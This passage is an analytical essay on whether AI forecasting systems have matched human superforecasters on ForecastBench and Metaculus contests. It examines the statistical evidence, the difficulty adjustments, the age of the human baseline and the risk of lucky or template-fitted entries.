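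There is little evidence from elsewhere on whether short-term forecasting skill carries over to longer horizons. The 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* noted that little work existed on the accuracy of long-range forecasts, and suggested studying whether people who are well calibrated over short periods are also well calibrated over long ones. Paleka and colleagues doubt that short-term success carries over, but the study they cite is about financial markets.

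The closest test of language models is *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which uses a simulated world that advances in turns. The models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. Their error in predicting quantities grew nearly fivefold over the same range. Models that did well in the simulation also tended to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, but the rank correlation across 30 models was only 0.43, which is modest support for treating the dataset score as a measure of general forecasting skill. The averages don't show whether the models that were best at 30 turns were still best at 210.

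*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) suggests that short horizons could even put AI at a disadvantage. It compared models with prediction markets at different times before questions resolved. Several leading models beat the market far in advance, but the market overtook them near the end because it absorbed breaking news faster. However, the shortest interval was the last three hours, so the result may not apply to horizons of months or years.

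The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides some evidence about human forecasters over about three years. It covers 38 questions that superforecasters and subject experts answered in 2022 and that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. If that holds more widely, an AI that matched superforecasters over several years would also match ordinary subject experts.

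In July 2026, FRI cited its stability analysis to call the Preliminary results robust, although earlier leaders there had slipped within weeks. For market questions, Dominus gives the agreement between early and later rankings as about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. This suggests that luck in the first 50 days has a limited effect on the rankings, but it doesn't show whether the same systems would lead at three or ten years, because there are no results at those horizons.

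Market questions have a different timing problem. Many, like the one about a human on Mars, can resolve early only as "yes". Another example, from the 2024 bank, was whether the Cavendish banana would fall below half of world banana exports in any year up to 2034. Suppose the true chance is 10%, the market price is 10%, and a forecaster answers 20%. An early "yes" gives an adjusted score of 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17, which is very good. A "no" gives 0.04 − 0.01 = +0.03, which is slightly bad. On average, one in ten such questions resolves "yes", and the nine small losses outweigh the one large gain. But until the deadlines pass, the ranking counts only the gain.

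FRI made this bias worse when it stopped scoring open questions against the crowd forecast. The effect on the superforecasters should be limited by now, because 57 of the 76 market questions on which Karger and colleagues scored them had resolved by August 2026.

### Kinds of forecasting that ForecastBench leaves out

All of ForecastBench's current questions have yes/no answers. Bastani and colleagues noted that this excludes single estimates of a quantity, questions with several possible outcomes, and full probability distributions. Good Judgment says most of its client work consists of these kinds of forecasts.

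ForecastBench also doesn't reward updating a forecast as news arrives, which Good Judgment considers central to how superforecasters work. Rewarding updates might not help people more than AI, though, since software can easily repeat a forecast every hour. The benchmark also doesn't test how well entrants choose questions. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems proposed questions that had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer or relied on data that didn't exist. This is an anecdote from a company with an interest in the result, but ForecastBench can't check it because it gives every entrant finished questions.

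The current rounds also lack the 2024 version's combination questions, which were harder. Models had to estimate the probability of each combination of two events, such as both happening or only the first. Including these questions roughly doubled the gap between the superforecasters and the best model, from 0.026 to 0.054 Brier points. The superforecasters never answered them directly. Karger and colleagues calculated answers for them by treating the two events as independent, which should have put the superforecasters at a disadvantage.

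Those were 2024 models, but AI still seems to do poorly on related questions. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, FRI found AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expected gradual improvement. FRI is working on a new test, with results expected in a few months. Alexander accepts that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but considers it an open problem how quickly that success fades on other kinds.

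Developers can also train for a fixed set of templates. Good Judgment argues that the superforecasters saw the dataset questions for the first time in 2024, while AI teams now know the templates and data sources in advance. FRI publishes the old questions with their answers, and Karger and colleagues encouraged people to train on them. Nobody can train on future outcomes, so a high score still reflects accurate forecasts. But a developer could build a separate statistical tool for each template and do well without improving on unfamiliar questions. Sampling evenly across subjects, which Karger and colleagues presented as a protection against overfitting, doesn't prevent this when the templates stay the same.

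Training for templates is unlikely to explain all of the recent progress, because AI has also caught up in a tournament that doesn't use them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus competition in which a team combining the ten best AI systems trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be chance. Good Judgment notes that the competition's questions are all short-term, so this result doesn't reduce the uncertainty about longer horizons.

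FRI planned to release its updated dataset questions and new quantile questions in fall 2026, but in early December there was still no sign of either. In a quantile question, the forecaster gives a value that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below, such as the 95th percentile of next week's change in Apple's share price. These questions would make better use of the financial data, because past prices help to predict how far a share might move, while whether it will rise is close to a coin flip. Updating the question templates would also make existing specialised tools less useful, at least for a while.

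## Comparing today's AI with human forecasts from July 2024

FRI also planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for fall 2026. The human scores on ForecastBench still come from a single survey in July 2024, so the parity announcement compared AI systems from 2026 with forecasts that humans had made two years earlier on different questions.

In that announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the Tournament leaderboard. Cassi AI's system had a p-value of 0.41, two entries from xAI had 0.15 and 0.16, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before. On the Preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

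By autumn the top overall scores were almost identical, with the superforecasters at 68.9 on the Brier Index and the best AI at 68.8 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

### What a p-value of 0.41 means

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead 41% of the time. So the data give no good reason to think that the superforecasters are better. But they don't show that the two are equal either, because a test with too few questions, such as ten, tends to give a high p-value even when one forecaster is more accurate.

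On market questions, Dominus reports that Cassi beat the due-date price by 0.022 Brier points (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their errors are roughly independent and the two intervals can be combined. The resulting 95% interval for the difference between them ranges from Cassi being 0.029 ahead to 0.020 behind. For scale, the overall gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was 0.020.

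The other entries have weaker support. A p-value of about 0.15 means the superforecasters were ahead by roughly one standard error, and the true gap could be nearly three times the measured one.

To demonstrate parity, FRI would have to choose the largest gap that still counts as parity and show that the whole interval lies within it. It hasn't done this, though its caveats are fair. It warned that many intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead and may shift as more questions resolve.

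### The projected dates

FRI had been predicting when parity would arrive by drawing a straight line through the scores of the best models. Bastani and colleagues published the first three of these dates, and Kučinskas and colleagues the other two:

| Projection | Published | Parity expected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market questions, Brier score | October 2025 | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 |
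| Dataset questions, Brier score | October 2025 | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 |
| All questions, Brier score | October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| All questions, Brier score | March 2026 | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |
| All questions, Brier Index | March 2026 | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |

The October dates had AI catching up on each half of the test before it caught up on the whole, probably because different models led on the two halves, and one model has to be good at both to catch up overall.

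The last two rows use the same forecasts, so the two-month difference comes only from the change of scale. Improving a Brier score from 0.12 to 0.10 adds 3.0 points to the index, while going from 0.10 to 0.08 adds 3.3. Steady progress in Brier points therefore curves upward on the index. A straight line fitted to the index does not capture that curve, so it reaches the human score later. Kučinskas and colleagues call the shift a modelling artifact and say they have no strong evidence about which scale shows more linear progress.

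July 2026 falls inside all five intervals, but this is weak support for the method because each interval is well over a year long. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that progress isn't linear.

Superforecasters also expected AI to overtake them, but not this soon. FRI surveyed them along with AI experts and the public, and published the results in February 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Several superforecasters said that an early AI win would be due in large part to the benchmark's design.

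### How the 2024 forecasts connect to 2026

Dominus counts 39 superforecasters, who forecast once, for the round of 21 July 2024. No entry from 2026 answered the same questions, so comparing the two groups requires some other link between them.

For dataset questions, FRI links the superforecasters to current models through a chain of older models. It can compare the superforecasters with models from July 2024 on the questions they shared, those models with somewhat newer ones on later questions, and so on up to the present. Dominus notes that FRI stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff. No model from July 2024 could still have been used this way by May 2026, so the chain must include at least two models between the superforecasters and a current entry.

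Each link adds error. If every comparison in a three-link chain has the same standard error, the whole chain's standard error is about 1.7 times as large. FRI averages over many chains, which reduces the noise but not any error the chains share. For example, a model without search may get worse as its knowledge goes out of date. The fixed-effects model assumes each forecaster's skill is constant, so this decline would show up in its estimates as harder questions, and newer entries would get credit for answering them. The one-year limit should keep this effect small, and stale knowledge matters less on dataset questions because they come with the latest value of the series.

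On market questions, ForecastBench uses the due-date market price to compare today's AI with the 2024 superforecasters, which works as long as that price was about as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. It may now be harder to beat. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes prediction markets growing into a multi-billion-dollar industry within a year, with AI traders among the winners. One founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the exchange Kalshi. If traders like this have made prices more accurate on the platforms ForecastBench uses, then today's AI is compared with more accurate prices than the superforecasters were, and its score understates how good it is.

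FRI lists the age of the human forecasts as its first caveat and says its comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time".

### Was the human score too low or too high?

Good Judgment argues that the 2024 survey didn't show what superforecasters can do, because they faced many questions under severe time pressure and didn't work in teams. Good Judgment understands that FRI assigned three superforecasters to each question and ended up with about eight on average. A basic order from Good Judgment includes at least 16 superforecasters, along with reviewers who challenge the forecasts and the chance to update them. In its reply to the parity announcement, Good Judgment added that teams did consistently better than individuals in randomized trials from its founders' research.

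Good Judgment sells this kind of teamwork and had no part in designing the survey, but the complaint about teams is serious. The number of people probably matters much less. If individual forecasts scatter around the group's average with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, averaging eight of them gives a Brier score about 0.14²/8 ≈ 0.0025 worse than averaging a very large group. Doubling the group to 16 would halve that gap, a gain of about 0.001, which is small next to the superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the market.

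Updating may have mattered more. AI entrants can search the news on the due date, while a superforecaster who answered early in the ten-day window and didn't return to the question relied on older information.

A reader of Bastani and colleagues' announcement made the opposite objection, that FRI was comparing a single model with the median of a crowd. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, so the reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. This was a good objection in October 2025, when the best AI was GPT-4.5 with a simple prompt, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

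68.9 is the score of the superforecasters' median forecast, though Harford calls it the score of the typical superforecaster. A typical individual would probably score lower, so some AI systems may have passed individual superforecasters before July 2026.

The 2024 survey also included members of the public. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.121 in Karger and colleagues' first results, against 0.096 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues reported that this median had fallen from second place to 22nd by October 2025, behind many models. Harford's figures a year later seem to contradict this, with the public at 62.8, ahead of ordinary language models at just over 61. This is probably because the figures come from different leaderboards. The October ranking came mostly from models that could see market prices, while Harford's figure for ordinary models appears to be for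 models that couldn't.

### How an unchanged forecast lost 4.7 points

Between April and August 2026, the average difficulty that FRI adds to market scores rose from 0.0561 to 0.0769. That alone lowered the superforecasters' market index, since their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173:

April: (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 80.3

August: (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 75.6

FRI adds the same amount to everyone's score on a given day, so this didn't put Cassi's system ahead, but it does hide progress. With August's difficulty, April's best AI entry on market questions would have scored about 71.8, nearly five points below the 76.6 that Cassi's system scored in August. The published scores show a rise of only 0.8 points, because the April entry was listed at 75.8. The due-date price scored 76.3 in April and 72.3 in August, so the April leader was slightly behind it and Cassi's system was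 well ahead.

Percentages have the same problem. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', from Brier scores of 0.059 and 0.039. Adding August's difficulty to the same two adjusted scores gives 0.079 and 0.060, which makes the AI's error 33% larger. The difference in Brier points is about 0.020 both times, so it is safer to quote than the percentage.

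### The best of many entries

FRI tests many systems and reports on the top ones. One superforecaster in its survey pointed out that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Suppose 20 entries are all truly worse than the superforecasters by one standard error. Each would have a 16% chance of scoring above them, and if their luck were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. The actual chance is lower because the entries answer many of the same questions and often rely on the same few models, so their luck tends to be correlated.

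Entrants who bet on a shared cause can benefit from this kind of luck. In Paleka and colleagues' example, the coins share a hidden two-to-one bias. An entrant who guesses its direction and forecasts a two-thirds chance of that side expects a Brier score of 0.22 if the guess is right and 0.33 if it is wrong. The average, 0.28, is worse than the 0.25 for an honest 50% forecast, but over a long series the guesser beats the honest forecaster half the time. If five entrants guess independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one ranks above the honest forecaster.

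ForecastBench's Yahoo Finance questions are about share prices, so an entrant who leans towards "yes" on all of them will look skilled after a rally. This kind of luck evens out for AI entries that take part in more rounds. The superforecasters had only one round, and all their share questions started from the same day in July 2024. If that day was lucky or unlucky for them, it has affected every comparison with them since. Dominus's intervals don't include this risk, because they come from resampling questions one at a time, as if the questions were unrelated.

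The Google DeepMind entries that briefly led the Preliminary leaderboard in March 2026 seem to have been lucky early on. Good Judgment called their lead noise in a small sample. Luck is a harder explanation to support for the 17 entries ahead in July, although they aren't all independent evidence, since at least three came from one company, Torchcast.

Cassi's lead on market questions also appeared early. The entry's name includes the date 10 May 2026, and Dominus dates Cassi's first lead over the superforecasters to 29 June. That was 50 days later, the first day the system could appear in the main ranking. FRI announced the result 17 days after that. Cassi still led in mid-August, which is encouraging, but the lead was based on questions that had resolved within about three months.

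### Contests on the same questions

The Metaculus contest in which AI has nearly caught up with professionals avoids most of these problems, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 contest. Ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site had three days for each of 99 questions. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the AI systems. Metaculus chose the ten AI systems by their results on other questions, so that none would be picked for lucky results on these 99, and then compared the two teams' combined forecasts.

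For a yes/no question that resolves "yes", the AI team's score is 100 × ln(AI probability / professionals' probability). A score of −20 means that if the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, the AI team gave it about 49%. At −1.25, the AI team gave it 59.3%. Wilson reports the summer result together with the earlier seasons:

| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
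|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (from p = 0.935) |

The professionals have still won every time, but their lead in the last two seasons could easily be luck. The high p-values have the same limitation as FRI's, but the intervals make these results better evidence. In spring, the data ruled out an average professional lead of more than about five points, which corresponds to 57% against 60%.

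These results also weaken Good Judgment's objection about teams, because the professionals could talk to each other and the AI team still came close. In its July reply, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as reporting that professionals won "by a large margin". That was true of the 2025 contests, but not of the two in 2026.

The professionals looked stronger when compared individually with the AI systems. Nine of the ten beat every individual AI system in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. The reader who objected to the crowd median would have expected the opposite. Part of the reason may be that each professional could see the others' forecasts, which already gave them some of the benefit of a crowd. Individual rankings are also noisier than team scores.

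The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest, with about fifty questions a season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August, including first, while the contest was still running. De Neufville works with Preseen but cautions that these are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. Luck plays a large part. When Alexander compared the spring top ten with the July standings for summer, only two people and two AI systems were in both, and one of Preseen's systems had dropped to 40th.

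An AI's ranking also depends on which humans it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple AI systems came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also came 33rd, below the middle. Many people in a large open contest answer only a few questions, so beating most of them isn't very impressive.

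### The new superforecaster round

Harford wrote that FRI was gathering more human forecasts, but by early December 2026 FRI had published no results from the new round. Alexander, who talked to people at FRI before writing about AI forecasting in November, still relied on the July announcement.

If current AI systems answer the same questions as the superforecasters, FRI will no longer need the chain of older models to compare them, and an unusual month will affect both groups' scores. The first dataset results can arrive within weeks, but many market questions will take months to resolve. The round would also need to be larger than the last one to show which group is more accurate if their scores are close. With 57 resolved market questions, the 95% interval for the superforecasters' margin over the market is 0.034 Brier points wide, about as large as the differences FRI is trying to measure.

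Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 design to "merely reset the clock". It would prefer a continuous public contest in which people and AI update their forecasts, with several question formats and questions chosen by real decision-makers. That would keep the human score current, but it would require paying superforecasters for as long as the contest runs.

A new human score will also measure something different from the old one. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Unless FRI bans this, and a ban would be hard to enforce, its next comparison will be between AI systems and people who use AI.
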